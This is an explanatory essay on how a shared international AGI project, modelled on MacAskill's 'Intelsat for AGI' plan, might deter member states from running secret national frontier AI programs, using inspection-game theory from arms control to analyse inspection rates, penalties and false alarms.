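# Secret National Programs Beside a Shared AI Project: Inspection Games and the Sharing Needed to Deter Them

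## Why would a member of a shared AI project keep a secret one of its own?

A shared AI project is a program that several states own and run together to build frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the day. Its members promise not to run frontier programs of their own. A covert program is a national frontier program that a member runs anyway and hides from the others. Arms control has faced a similar problem for decades, in which a state signs a treaty, collects the benefits and secretly continues a weapons program.

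States have two main reasons to pool their efforts. Frontier models take enormous quantities of specialised chips and electricity, and Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that no middle power can match American or Chinese capabilities alone, though several together could preserve some real choice. Pooling could also let members control their pace. A project without close rivals could slow down at a dangerous moment, for a few months at a time, without losing its lead. A covert program would undermine that option, since members that suspect another of racing ahead can hardly risk a pause.

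### One proposal in detail

The most concrete plan for a shared project is in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a note by the philosopher William MacAskill, published by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to very advanced AI. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do essentially every economically useful task people do, more cheaply than people can. MacAskill calls the plan "Intelsat for AGI", after the organisation that the United States and its allies founded in 1964 to own and manage a global satellite communications system.

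The founding members would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, on which the supply of advanced chips depends. Other countries, including China, could buy in later. The United States would hold 52% of the equity and the other eight founders 15% between them, an average of less than 2% each. Another 10% would go to all countries "in good standing", half split equally and half by population. The remaining 23% would go on sale in stages to other states and to companies. Equity would bring a share of the profits and, for states only, votes.

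In return, the members stop racing. Under the draft treaty, a member could train a model with more than 10^27 FLOP (floating-point operations, a computer's basic arithmetic steps) only with the project's approval and under oversight to check that the model does not gain the ability to meaningfully automate AI research. The project could change this threshold as algorithms improve. In these terms, a covert program is a training run above the threshold that the project has not approved.

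Countries outside the project keep their good standing by verifiably staying below the line and not attacking members. In return, they get their share of equity, paid access to some of the project's models over a network, the right to trade in AI products, and a promise that members will not use AI to violate their sovereignty. Members can also buy frontier chips. A country that loses its good standing loses these benefits, and the project shuts it out of all AI-related trade, which is the plan's main punishment.

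MacAskill worries most about cheating by the largest member. Half of the project's data centres would be in the United States, so the US government might seize them once AGI existed. The plan has two safeguards against this. The leaders of every founding state would have access to kill switches for the data centres. If technically feasible, the project would also encrypt the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and give a part to each founder, so that decrypting them would require the consent of two thirds of the founders.

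The draft treaty makes good standing depend on verifiable behaviour, but it has no inspectors, schedule of visits or standard of proof. The United States holds 52% of the votes, enough to carry most decisions, which need a simple majority. It could also block any finding against itself, because enforcement counts as a major decision and needs two thirds of the votes. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the historical study behind the plan, had already left enforcement as an open question, including whether anyone could enforce the rules on a member that had gained a decisive advantage.

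MacAskill expects many of the specifics to be wrong, and Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) describes most of this work as closer to work in progress than the group's usual publications. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) instead favours a US-led partnership between allied governments and companies, on the grounds that a fully state-run project is very unlikely and that firms would oppose being shut out of the frontier. The role of firms also matters for covert programs, because where private companies do the frontier work, a state that gives up its "national program" is in effect promising to restrain its own firms, and it may not know everything they do.

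As of December 2026, no shared AI project of this kind exists. The closest is the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), which Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched with the European Commission in Paris on 2 December. It pools public computing capacity and private investment to create a laboratory, according to Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026). Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* puts the initial funding at over €1 billion and the start of operations in the second quarter of 2027. Development continues outside the laboratory, and at the same gathering the French developer Mistral AI and the Dutch machine maker ASML committed to building computing capacity for cutting-edge models. The United States and China are even further from pooling anything. In September 2026 they agreed to hold a dialogue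 and open a channel for AI incidents, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

### Motives

The obvious motive is a decisive lead. MacAskill considers a world in which political leaders believe that AI algorithms could become 100,000 times more efficient within a year. Those leaders might value a few months alone at the front more than any lawful share of a common project. The temptation is stronger when the other members comply, because a cheat then gets further ahead than it would in an open race. It matters mostly for members with the chips and engineers to take the lead, which a country like New Zealand could not do even if it hid a data centre.

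A small member might want one anyway, as insurance against the project's collapse. MacAskill's treaty is explicitly interim: permanent arrangements must follow within five years of AGI, or in 2045 if that comes sooner. The original Intelsat went through the same kind of renegotiation. Its permanent agreements, which took effect in 1973, capped the American vote at 40%, where it had started at 60.1%, and took management away from COMSAT, the American company that had run the system. A member that sees such a negotiation coming has reason to want something to fall back on if it goes badly. MacAskill even lists the threat to build a rival "Airbus for AGI" among the ways allies could push Washington into accepting the project. A state that dismantles its own capacity on joining gives up that threat. (A secret program is a poor bargaining tool, though, since a threat works only on people who know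 about it. Its value lies in the day after a breakup.)

A member may also start a secret program out of fear that others are cheating, even if it sincerely prefers that nobody race. This suspicion is hard to dispel because a successfully hidden program looks the same from outside as no program at all.

A member might also keep a secret project because it distrusts the dominant member. In MacAskill's plan, the United States decides most questions alone and hosts half of the computing power, and the companies named as possible contractors are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Its partners would depend on American goodwill for access. Governments already worry about such dependence in AI generally. The European Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, complained at the Paris meeting that the United States and China had restricted access to advanced technologies over the past year,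 and called for investment where "the risks of dependency are the greatest", as Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race* reported. Canada, a founder in MacAskill's plan, has put sovereign capacity ahead of comprehensive AI legislation, according to Council on Foreign Relations' *Canada's AI Playbook*. These are open policies, not evidence that either would cheat, but they suggest that partner governments would resist promising to depend permanently on a US-led project.

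Joining weakens some of these motives, because a member with reliable access to the best models has less need to build its own. This is a standard argument for inviting more countries in. Better guarantees or a larger share might satisfy a government that fears abandonment, but would do much less for one that wants to win. An inspector who finds a hidden data centre will usually not know which kind of government built it.

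### Diversion and undeclared programs

A member can cheat in two ways, which leave different traces. Diversion means taking resources, such as chips, computing time, staff or a copy of the model, from declared sites (those the member has reported to the project) for secret national use. An undeclared program has its own chips, buildings and power supply, none of which the member has reported.

Aarne and Petrie (2025) make a similar distinction for AI chips in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*. They study security processors that would sit alongside each AI chip and let its owner prove how the chip had been used. A cheat could move these chips from a legitimate data centre to a secret one, or tamper with them in place. It could also avoid the system by making chips without the processor or by stockpiling older chips that never had one. Inspectors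 can track chips from the factory onwards and notice when some go missing. They can't do this for chips that were never recorded, so Aarne and Petrie look to national intelligence agencies to search for the people and facilities involved.

Aarne and Petrie estimate that a cheat would have to compromise a large number of chips to develop a new frontier model in breach of the rules, but only a few to adapt an existing one, and perhaps a single device to extract a powerful model from the protected system. A member could therefore use a small diversion to steal the project's model, then build on it at an undeclared site. Building on the stolen model would cost less than starting a program from nothing. MacAskill's proposal to split the model's weights is meant to block this route, so it matters a great deal whether it can be made to work.

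### Returns and know-how

What a member receives from the project also affects its temptation to cheat. A share of the profits, access to models that run on the project's own machines, votes and the right to buy chips all give the member something to lose, because the project can stop them on the day it catches the member cheating. But the project cannot take back know-how, such as training methods, technical designs, copied weights or the experience of engineers who have gone home. A member keeps these after expulsion, and even before then they make a covert program cheaper and more likely to succeed. Chips fall in between, because the project can refuse to sell more but cannot easily recover those already delivered.

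Members of the original Intelsat received returns on the capital they had invested and had free access to the system's inventions, technical data and information. In the early 1960s the European powers had considered threatening to set up a rival system, but dropped the idea because their technology was not good enough. The interim agreements of 1964 disallowed separate regional systems; the permanent ones kept the language of a single system but included a procedure for setting up others. In the 1980s regional systems such as EUTELSAT and ArabSat were competing with Intelsat. Members that had once been too weak to compete had become able to, though the shared data may not be the reason. European governments also had their own space research organisation, and they had fifteen years or more to improve their satellite technology.

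MacAskill's plan leans towards giving members returns. The organisation would own the intellectual property, members would hold encrypted fragments of the weights, and outsiders would get access to models without possessing them. Keeping know-how inside the project may be harder than writing a treaty that requires it. One person commenting online on *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* thought that preventing the technology from spreading inside a multilateral project would be "hard, if not impossible", and that this alone might sink the idea. The idea could survive if the project confined the most sensitive work to a few people, but then most members would get less for their promise, and members whose engineers did that work would get more.

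### Some vocabulary from game theory

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. A player's *payoff* is a number for how much an outcome is worth to that player, counting everything it cares about, including money, prestige and fear. The numbers below are invented for illustration.

Suppose honest membership is worth 10 to a state. A covert program that stays hidden adds 6, for a total of 16. A state that is caught loses its share and suffers a penalty, for a total of −2. Since the state cannot know whether inspectors will catch it, it compares *expected values*, which are found by multiplying each payoff by its probability and adding the results. If the chance of being caught is p, cheating has an expected value of 16(1 − p) − 2p, or 16 − 18p. This equals the value of honest membership at p = 1/3, so cheating is the better choice below that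 point and honesty is better above it. For example, the expected value of cheating is 12.4 at p = 0.2 and 7 at p = 0.5.

The motives above change these numbers. If the state believes there is a 30% chance that the project will collapse and its share become worthless, whether or not it cheats, honest membership is worth only 7. Hidden cheating is worth 13, since the covert program survives the collapse. If the penalty for being caught is unchanged, inspectors need a 40% chance of catching the state to make honesty the better choice. The numbers change because the state has less to lose, not because it has become greedier.

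An *equilibrium* is a combination of strategies, one for each player, in which no player would do better by changing only its own. Suppose each of two members would cheat, by running a secret program, only as insurance against the other. Each gets 10 if both are honest and 4 if both cheat. If only one cheats, it gets 8 and the honest member gets 1. Both staying honest is an equilibrium, because a member that cheated alone would drop from 10 to 8. Both cheating is also an equilibrium, because a member that stopped alone would drop from 4 to 1. Which one they end up in depends on what each expects of the other, so two states that would both prefer honesty can still end up with secret programs. If the payoff for cheating alone rises from 8 to 12, as it might for a state that wants a lead, mutual honesty is no longer an equilibrium, and reassurance will not restore it. Something outside the game,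 such as inspection with penalties, has to change the payoffs.

A *mixed strategy* is a choice made at random with fixed probabilities. If an inspector can visit only one of two sites each month, choosing by coin toss keeps the member from knowing in advance which site will go unvisited, as it would with a fixed timetable. Aarne and Petrie apply the same idea to chip production. If inspectors test a random one in every thousand finished devices, a single compromised device has a 99.9% chance of going untested, but the chance that none of 1,000 compromised devices is tested is only about 37%. Cheating on the scale that a frontier program needs is therefore much riskier than cheating with one chip.

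*Deterrence* means making the expected value of cheating lower than that of honesty, so that a member able to cheat chooses not to. Prevention instead removes the option, as split weights would if they worked. Deterrence depends on the member's own estimates. A government that thinks its secret services can fool any inspector will put p, the chance of detection, near zero whatever the inspectors can really do, and one that doubts the others would carry out the punishment will discount the penalty. The project can try to raise either estimate, or it can make honest membership worth more by increasing the member's share up to the sharing threshold, the smallest share at which honesty is worth at least as much as cheating.

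## What is an inspection game?

An inspection game is a mathematical model with two players, an inspector and an inspectee. The inspector checks whether the inspectee is following a rule but cannot check everything, and the inspectee may gain by secretly breaking the rule. In a shared AI project, the inspector would be the project's verification body and the inspectee would be a member state.

In an inspection game, an inspector tries to deter an opponent from breaking an agreement, and the opponent plans around the inspections. The inspector does best when there are no violations to find. *Inspection Games over Time* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2020) distinguishes these games from two similar problems. Quality control also samples a few items out of many, but faulty goods do not try to avoid the sample. A submarine tries to escape the destroyer hunting it, but it breaks no agreement by doing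 so.

### Origins in arms control

The classic version comes from RAND, an American research institute. Dresher's *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements* (1962) considers an inspector who may examine only a fixed number of items or events, such as goods coming off an assembly line under a treaty that limits military production, or seismic events under a nuclear test ban. Ordinary sampling theory assumes that nobody has tampered with what is being sampled, but a state that is breaking a treaty has good reason to tamper with it.

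Ferguson and Melolidakis, in *On the Inspection Game*, describe Dresher's problem as a game between a customs inspector and a smuggler. The game lasts a set number of stages, and the inspector can be on duty in only some of them. The smuggler may make one run, learns of each inspection as it happens, and so always knows how many remain. If the inspector uses them all early, the smuggler can make the run afterwards without being caught, but if the inspector saves them, the smuggler may make the run before they are used.

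Dresher's version of the game was zero-sum, meaning that one side won whatever the other lost, so the inspector gained from catching a violation. Michael Maschler dropped that assumption in 1966. Under a treaty, a caught breach is bad for the inspector too, because it means that the inspection regime has failed. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2016) describes treating a caught breach as bad for both sides as a standard assumption in the field.

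Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues (1996), in *Inspection games in arms control*, divide the early history of inspection games into three phases. From about 1961 to 1968, researchers worked mainly on a nuclear test ban and paid more attention to strategy than to measurement error. From then until about 1985, they worked mainly on the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, under which inspectors had to check that states were not diverting nuclear material from civilian plants. Inspectors relied on material accountancy, which compares the amount that ought to be in a plant with the amount they measure there. Measurements are never exact, so the models had to include statistical tests of whether a gap came from diversion or measurement error. Diversion of chips or computing time from a shared project's declared data centres would raise much the same problem. After 1985, new treaties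 with more far-reaching verification covered intermediate-range missiles, conventional forces in Europe and chemical weapons. Iraq and North Korea had meanwhile exposed apparent failures in the non-proliferation system, and researchers began to study how the politics and technology of verification affect each other.

The theory has since spread beyond arms control. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) surveys its uses in auditing, insurance and environmental surveillance. Nuclear safeguards are still the central application, and Avenhaus and Krieger wrote their book within a German program that supports the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear plants. They take the inspector's main objective, deterring cheating "by the risk of early detection", from a 1972 IAEA document.

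### The two-by-two game

The simplest inspection game leaves out timing. The member chooses whether to comply or cheat, and the inspector chooses whether to visit, neither knowing the other's choice. If the member cheats, a visit always detects it.

A member that complies gets 0, whether or not the inspector visits. If it cheats, it gains d when the inspector stays away and loses b when the inspector visits. The inspector gets 0 if it stays away and the member complies. If it visits a compliant member, it loses e, which covers staff, money and some ill feeling. It loses a if it catches a breach and c if it misses one. A wasted visit is the smallest of these losses and a missed breach is the largest, so e < a < c.

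| | Member complies | Member cheats |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector visits | Inspector −e, member 0 | Inspector −a, member −b |
| Inspector stays away | Inspector 0, member 0 | Inspector −c, member +d |

As an invented example, let d = 40, b = 60, e = 1, a = 5 and c = 20. The two players' payoffs are on separate scales, so the member's 40 can't be compared with the inspector's 20.

The game has no equilibrium in which both players make a definite choice, because in each of the four cells one of them would do better by switching. If the inspector always visits, the member does best to comply. But if the member always complies, the inspector loses 1 point on every visit and does better to stay at home. If the inspector stays at home, the member can gain 40 by cheating. And if the member cheats, the inspector does better to visit and lose 5 than to stay at home and lose 20.

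The only stable outcome is a mixed one, in which each player randomises so that the other has no reason to prefer either option. Suppose the inspector visits with probability p. Cheating is then worth (1 − p)d − pb to the member on average, and complying is worth 0. The two are equal when

p = d / (b + d).

In the example this is 40/100, or 40%. The member would always cheat if inspections were any rarer, and never cheat if they were any more frequent. For the state in the earlier example, with d = 6 and b = 12, the formula gives the same threshold of one third.

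Now suppose the member cheats with probability q. A visit costs the inspector (1 − q)e + qa on average, and staying away costs it qc. These are equal when

q = e / (e + c − a).

With the numbers above, q is 1/16, or 6.25%. The inspector's average loss is 1.25 whichever option it takes. The member's average payoff is 0, the same as it gets by complying, so in this equilibrium the possibility of cheating hurts the inspector without benefiting the member.

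The 6.25% chance of cheating is easier to understand as the inspector's uncertainty about a government's intentions, since no cabinet would decide on a secret AI program at random. If the inspector thought the chance was much lower, visits would not be worthwhile, and if it thought the chance was much higher, it would visit every time.

### Heavier penalties, fewer inspections

Each formula contains only the other player's payoffs, so the inspection rate depends on what the member stands to gain and lose, and the cheating rate depends on what the inspector loses from visits, discoveries and missed breaches. If the project raises the penalty so that b goes from 60 to 160, the inspection rate falls to 40/200, or 20%, and the cheating rate stays at 6.25%.

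This happens because the inspector anticipates the effect of the penalty. If it kept visiting 40% of the time, the member would never cheat. The visits would then be wasted, so the inspector would cut them until cheating became worthwhile again. The heavier penalty also leaves the inspector no better off. Its average loss from wasted visits and caught breaches falls from 0.5 to 0.25, but its average loss from missed breaches rises from 0.75 to 1, so the total is still 1.25.

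The table below changes one number at a time.

| Change to the example | Inspection rate | Cheating rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 6.25% |
| Loss when caught (b) rises from 60 to 160 | 20% | 6.25% |
| Gain from hidden cheating (d) rises from 40 to 80 | 57% | 6.25% |
| Cost of a wasted visit (e) rises from 1 to 2 | 40% | 11.8% |
| Cost of a missed breach (c) rises from 20 to 40 | 40% | 2.8% |
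| Cost of a caught breach (a) rises from 5 to 19 | 40% | 50% |

The last row describes a project whose governments would find proof of cheating almost as bad as the cheating itself, perhaps because proof would break up the project. The inspector then has little reason to look, and the member cheats half the time. If discovering a breach were worse for the inspector than missing one, the inspector would never visit and the member would always cheat.

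The political scientist George Tsebelis used this result to criticise a common way of reasoning about policy. *The Abuse of Probability in Political Analysis* (Tsebelis, 1989) compares two decisions. Someone without an umbrella who is deciding whether to stay at home needs to know only the chance of rain. A driver in a hurry who is deciding whether to speed faces police officers, who have plans of their own. Tsebelis called treating the second problem like the first the Robinson Crusoe fallacy, and he found examples of it in work on regulation, economic sanctions and organisations. The earlier example, in which a state weighed honesty against cheating at a fixed chance of discovery, also ignored the inspectors' own plans. That calculation gives the right threshold, but it doesn't show whether the inspectors will meet it.

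Tsebelis (1990), in *Penalty has no Impact on Crime*, applied the argument to criminology, where one school wanted to reduce crime by improving social conditions and another by raising penalties. The two-by-two game gives little support to either approach, since both change the offender's payoffs.

The same logic casts doubt on deterring covert programs by sharing more. A member that cheats undetected keeps its share, so a larger share leaves d unchanged but raises b, because the member has more to lose if the inspector catches it. In the two-by-two game, a project could therefore double every member's share and see as much cheating as before, with fewer inspections.

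### Objections to the result

Weissing and Ostrom (1991), in *Crime and Punishment*, judged that Tsebelis's critique had "weathered the storm of commentaries" it provoked. The algebra is simple enough that nobody needs to dispute it, and the more serious objections concern whether real enforcement has the structure of the two-by-two game.

Hirshleifer and Rasmusen (1992), in *Are Equilibrium Strategies Unaffected by Incentives?*, showed that the result depends on who moves first. If the inspector commits to a plan before the member chooses, it can't cut its visits when the penalty rises. With visits fixed at 40%, raising b from 60 to 160 lowers the average payoff from cheating from 0 to −40, so the higher penalty deters cheating. A project would therefore get much more deterrence from its penalties and shares if it could commit its inspectors to a plan in advance.

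Hirshleifer and Rasmusen also found that, even when both sides move at once, the result holds only if the choices are discrete and the change in payoffs is small enough. Suppose a member that cheats still comes out 10 points ahead after being caught, so that b is −10. The member then cheats every time, and the inspector visits every time. A penalty large enough to raise b to 60 cuts cheating from 100% to 6.25%, but increases beyond that point don't reduce it further. A member that kept copied model weights and trained engineers after its expulsion could well be in this position, in which case a harsher penalty would matter a great deal.

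Discreteness matters because an inspector usually chooses how much to inspect, not just whether to. Each extra visit may cost more than the last, since the inspector has to send less experienced staff or disrupt more work. When a heavier penalty halves the inspection rate, the last visit costs less, so a smaller risk of cheating is enough to justify it. If its cost fell from 1 to 0.5, the cheating rate would fall from 6.25% to 3.2%. Under these conditions, heavier penalties reduce both inspections and cheating.

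*Is the Severity of the Penalty an Effective Deterrent?* (2016) argues that Tsebelis's result is misleading because the two players' payoffs are linked, above all in tax evasion. A tax authority may collect the fines it imposes, so a heavier fine also makes catching a cheat more valuable to the inspector. If the larger penalty in the example turned the inspector's loss of 5 on a discovery into a gain of 5, the rate of cheating would drop to 1/26, or 3.8%.

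When the players are states, a harsher penalty can also increase cheating, because it may hurt the countries that impose it. Under the trade exclusion in MacAskill's plan, for example, the project would lose part of its own chip supply if it cut off the Netherlands or South Korea. If a harsher sanction raised the inspector's loss on a discovery from 5 to 12, cheating would rise to 1/9, or 11%, because the inspector would be less keen to find anything. A penalty that gave the offender's forfeited share to the other members would reduce cheating, but it would also give them a motive to make false accusations.

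The best direct test comes from Rauhut and Junker (2009), *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making*, which reports two laboratory experiments with 196 people at the University of Leipzig. Participants earned money in a quiz and then played 30 rounds in groups of four, which changed every round. Two people in each group could steal from each other, and for each theft the thief gained 5 points and the victim lost 10. The other two each watched one potential thief. They could spend 5 points to inspect, and earned 10 if they caught a theft. The punishment was 6 points for half of the rounds and 25 for the other half. The second experiment reversed the order to rule out an effect of timing.

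With these payoffs, players in equilibrium steal half the time at both levels of punishment, and the inspection rate drops from 83% to 20% when the punishment rises. In the experiment, inspections dropped by less than predicted, and theft fell too. Punishment affected theft more than it affected inspection. People inspected more and stole less than the equilibrium predicts under heavy punishment, and inspected less and stole more under light punishment. Rauhut and Junker then simulated players who misjudge how others behave and players who make random errors in their own choices, and concluded that real people do both. They argue that punishment reduces theft because people are not clever enough to play the equilibrium.

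It is hard to know how far these findings carry over to governments. The participants played strangers for a few euros and had 30 rounds to learn. A government deciding on a covert program has analysts, lawyers and spies, which might bring its behavior closer to what the theory predicts, but it makes the decision rarely and gets little feedback. The fall in inspections seems more likely to carry over, since it appeared even among people who played the game imperfectly. A verification body that reports several years without a violation under a severe penalty will probably have trouble defending its budget.

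*Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (2025) raises the related objection that the standard solution needs perfectly rational players who deliberately randomise. It instead uses evolutionary game theory, which models how successful strategies displace unsuccessful ones in a population. This approach suits fare dodgers better than states, because a shared project might have nine members, each watching the others closely.

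### Where the assumptions fit states badly

The two-by-two game is played only once, but membership lasts for years, so a member can watch how the inspectors work, count their visits and wait. It can also cheat in steps, which may differ in value. Von Stengel's version of Dresher's game allows for this, with the example of a state that steals nuclear material a little at a time and gains most from the theft that completes a bomb. A state running a covert AI program would probably also gain most from the final steps, because a half-finished training run is worth little.

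A state also differs from the offenders in most models of crime. Andreozzi (2010), in *Inspection games with long-run inspectors*, studies one long-term inspector who faces a population of short-sighted would-be criminals. In a shared project, both the inspector and the member state would be there for the long run. The member could study the inspector for a decade, and the inspector could earn a reputation for continuing to inspect even after years without finding a violation.

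The game also assumes that each side knows the other's payoffs. Avenhaus and Krieger's book distinguishes technical parameters, such as the probability of detection, from political ones, which describe how much each side values the possible outcomes. An inspector that assumes the member will cheat and only wants to detect it quickly can plan with technical parameters alone. To work out whether the member will cheat at all, it also needs the political ones, which it has to guess.

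An inspector that misjudges the member's payoffs may visit too rarely to deter cheating. Suppose it visits 40% of the time because it believes that a hidden program is worth 40 to the member. If the program is really worth 80, cheating has an average payoff of 24, and the member cheats every time. The member also cheats every time if it puts its loss from the penalty at 30 when the inspector thinks it is 60. An inspector that is unsure of these numbers should visit more often than the formula recommends, since an unnecessary visit does much less harm than a missed program. How much more often depends on how wrong it might be, and governments have strong reasons to hide how much they want a lead.

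The least realistic assumption for AI is that inspectors will always detect a breach. An inspector can visit a declared data centre, find nothing wrong and still know nothing about an undeclared one elsewhere. *Imperfect inspection games over time* (2002) allows for visits that miss a breach and for false alarms against an honest operator. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) adds that a rational cheat will choose the route inspectors monitor least well, so a verification system is about as good as its weakest part. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), discovery becomes more likely the more closely the other side monitors and the longer the secret work takes, but it deters cheating only if it comes before the cheat has gained its lead.

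## How should an inspector with limited means act?

The inspector in the two-by-two game loses 1.25 on average, partly because it cannot commit to a plan. It does better if it can announce how often it will visit and must then do so. Game theorists call this inspector leadership.

### Announcing the inspection rate

The inspector announces the probability of an inspection but not the dates. In the earlier example, a member gains 40 from a hidden breach and loses 60 from a caught one. Suppose the project announces that a random draw will send inspectors to a member's sites in 41% of months. Cheating is then worth 0.59 × 40 − 0.41 × 60 = −1 to the member, so it complies. With no breaches, the inspector loses only 0.41 from wasted visits, about a third of its loss without the announcement. The member's payoff is 0 in both cases.

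If the inspector announced 39%, the member would have an expected gain of 1 from cheating. It would cheat every time, and the inspector would lose 0.39 × 5 + 0.61 × 20 = 14.15. Setting the rate too high does much less harm. Going from 41% to 50% adds only 0.09 to the inspector's loss, and it also deters a member whose hidden program is worth anything up to 60. At exactly 40%, the member is indifferent between cheating and complying. In von Stengel's solution it complies, because the inspector could otherwise ensure compliance by announcing a slightly higher rate. He traces this argument to a 1991 paper by Avenhaus, Okada and Zamir.

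Only the inspector can lead in this way. Maschler (1966), in *A price leadership method for solving the inspector's non‐constant‐sum game*, points out that the other player has promised to comply and can't openly threaten to break that promise. For example, a member state could hardly announce a plan to run a secret AI program 6% of the time.

Penalties also work when the inspector commits first, as Hirshleifer and Rasmusen found. If the member's loss rises from 60 to 160, the inspector can announce a rate just above 20% instead of 40%, and the member still complies. A heavier penalty, or a larger share to lose, therefore reduces the inspections needed to deter cheating.

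The inspector's dislike of discovering breaches also matters less. In the simultaneous game, the member cheated half the time when governments considered a discovered breach almost as bad as a missed one. Under leadership there are no breaches to discover, so this dislike does not affect the calculation.

### Why the member has to believe it

An announced inspection plan that succeeds gives the inspector a reason to abandon it, since visits to a compliant member are wasted. If the member expects the inspector to give in, the announcement has no effect. It helps only if the member believes that the visits will continue even if they find nothing for years.

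Maschler's remedy was a "roulette wheel", a random device whose odds both sides can check. The member must not learn the result before deciding what to do, or it would cheat in the months when no inspection was drawn. A shared project could let the members audit each month's draw after the month ended.

A random inspection schedule is no use without money for the visits. The models of Avenhaus and Krieger take the number of inspections as given, which they defend as a fair description of the IAEA because governments agree on how often its inspectors will visit and then provide the budget. An inspector in this position gains nothing by skipping a visit. A shared AI project could do the same by writing the inspection rate into its treaty and funding it years ahead.

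The members would still control the budget, though, and in MacAskill's plan the United States could win most votes alone. Unless the treaty protected the inspection rate, the largest member might be able to reduce inspections of its own sites.

### Missed breaches

The analysis so far assumes that every visit to a cheating member uncovers the breach. If visits sometimes miss it, the inspector has to visit more often to reach the same detection probability. To reach 40% with visits that find half of all breaches, it must visit in 80% of months. If visits find only a third of breaches, even a visit every month leaves the detection probability below 40%, so no announced visit rate will deter the member.

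The errors inspectors make depend partly on what they check. Some checks are close to yes or no, such as whether a seal is broken. An inspector who checks a sample of seals can miss a broken one but will rarely report an intact one as broken. An inspector who estimates a data centre's computing time from its electricity use, however, will almost never match the logs exactly, even when the operator is honest. Making the test stricter will then catch more cheats but also accuse more honest members.

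### False alarms

Let α be the probability that the inspector accuses a member that has complied, and let h be the cost to that member before it clears its name, perhaps in halted work, suspended access and damaged reputation. Honest membership is now worth −αh on average instead of 0. If p is the probability of detecting a real breach, cheating is worth (1 − p)d − pb, which is the same as d − p(b + d). The member complies if −αh is at least as large as this, which means

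p ≥ (d + αh) / (b + d).

This rearranges a condition that Avenhaus and Okada (1992), in *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games*, use to find the inspector's best test. With d = 40, b = 60, h = 30 and a false-alarm probability of 5%, the inspector needs a detection probability of 41.5%. False accusations weaken deterrence because they make honesty less worthwhile, so at a false-alarm probability of 20% the inspector needs 46%. If the project expelled members on a false alarm just as it would for real cheating, so that h was 60, the inspector would need 52% at that same false-alarm probability.

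The larger problem is that the inspector can't choose the rates of false alarms and missed breaches separately. Statisticians treat this kind of decision as a *hypothesis test*. The inspector assumes that the member complied, and rejects that assumption only if the measurements would be surprising for an honest member. The inspector chooses how surprising they have to be, and a higher bar means fewer false alarms but more missed breaches.

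Suppose an inspector can measure a site's computing time with errors that follow a bell curve and have a standard deviation of 2% of the total. A covert program would need to divert 3% of the total. An alarm is raised when the gap between the site's logs and the inspector's estimate exceeds some limit.

| Alarm if the gap exceeds | False alarms | Diversions detected | Detection needed to deter | Result |
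|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.7% | 1% | 20% | 40.3% | Member cheats |
| 3.4% | 4.3% | 41.3% | 41.3% | Just deterred |
| 2.6% | 10% | 59% | 43% | Deterred |

Avenhaus and Okada's inspector would choose the middle row. The member complies under either of the last two tests, so any alarm would be false, and a false alarm rate above the necessary 4.3% would hurt both sides for no benefit. A limit of one false alarm in a hundred would be too low to deter cheating.

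More accurate instruments would help a great deal. If the typical error fell from 2% to 1%, the inspector could deter the same diversion with fewer than one false alarm in a thousand tests. If the error stayed at 2% and the covert program needed to divert just 1% of the computing time, the inspector could deter it only by falsely accusing honest members in about 30% of tests, which no government would accept.

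A cheating member also chooses how to spread its diversion over time and across sites, and Avenhaus and Okada have the inspector prepare for the pattern that is hardest to detect. Once the inspector has fixed a false-alarm rate, finding the most sensitive test is a purely statistical problem, which a standard result, the Neyman–Pearson lemma, often solves. The member's payoffs matter only for choosing the false-alarm rate, and only as ratios. This is useful to an inspector that knows its instruments well but has to guess what governments want.

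Repeated testing makes false alarms a bigger problem. If inspectors ran the test in the middle row every month, an honest member would face a false alarm about once every 23 months, and nine members with one such site each would together face four or five a year. A member that diverted 3% every month would go 2.4 months on average before an alarm. Avenhaus and Okada show that the average waits for a false alarm and for a true one are the right measures to compare when both sides care how soon an alarm comes. If only the final verdict counts, the inspector may as well collect all its measurements before deciding. A shared AI project couldn't wait like that, because a verdict after the covert program had succeeded would come too late.

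### When the member can count the visits

A fixed number of visits creates a further problem, central to Dresher's game, because the member can count them. The game lasts n periods, the inspector has m visits, and the member can cheat at most once. The member's payoff is 1 for a hidden breach, −1 for a caught one, which ends the game, and 0 for complying throughout.

The smallest interesting case has two periods and one visit, and can be solved by hand. The table gives the member's payoff for each combination of choices in the first period.

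| First period | Member waits | Member cheats |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector visits | 1 | −1 |
| Inspector saves the visit | 0 | 1 |

If the inspector visits while the member waits, no visits are left and the member can safely cheat in the second period, for a gain of 1. If the inspector saves the visit while the member waits, the inspector will certainly come in the second period, so the member complies and gets 0.

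If the inspector visits in the first period with probability x, waiting is worth x to the member and cheating at once is worth (1 − x) − x, or 1 − 2x. The two are equal when x = 1/3, so the member's expected gain is 1/3 even though the inspector can cover half of the periods. The member has this advantage only because it knows when the visits have run out. If it couldn't see them, the inspector could choose a period by tossing a coin, and cheating would be worth nothing on average.

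Larger games work in the same way, because each choice leads to a smaller game that is already solved. Von Stengel gives a general formula. If being caught costs the member b times what a hidden breach would gain it, the member's expected gain is

C(n − 1, m) / [C(n, 0)b^m + C(n, 1)b^(m−1) + … + C(n, m)],

where C(n, m) is the number of ways to choose m things from n. For two periods, one visit and b = 1, this gives 1/(1 + 2), or 1/3. The table applies it to twelve periods, for example the months of a year.

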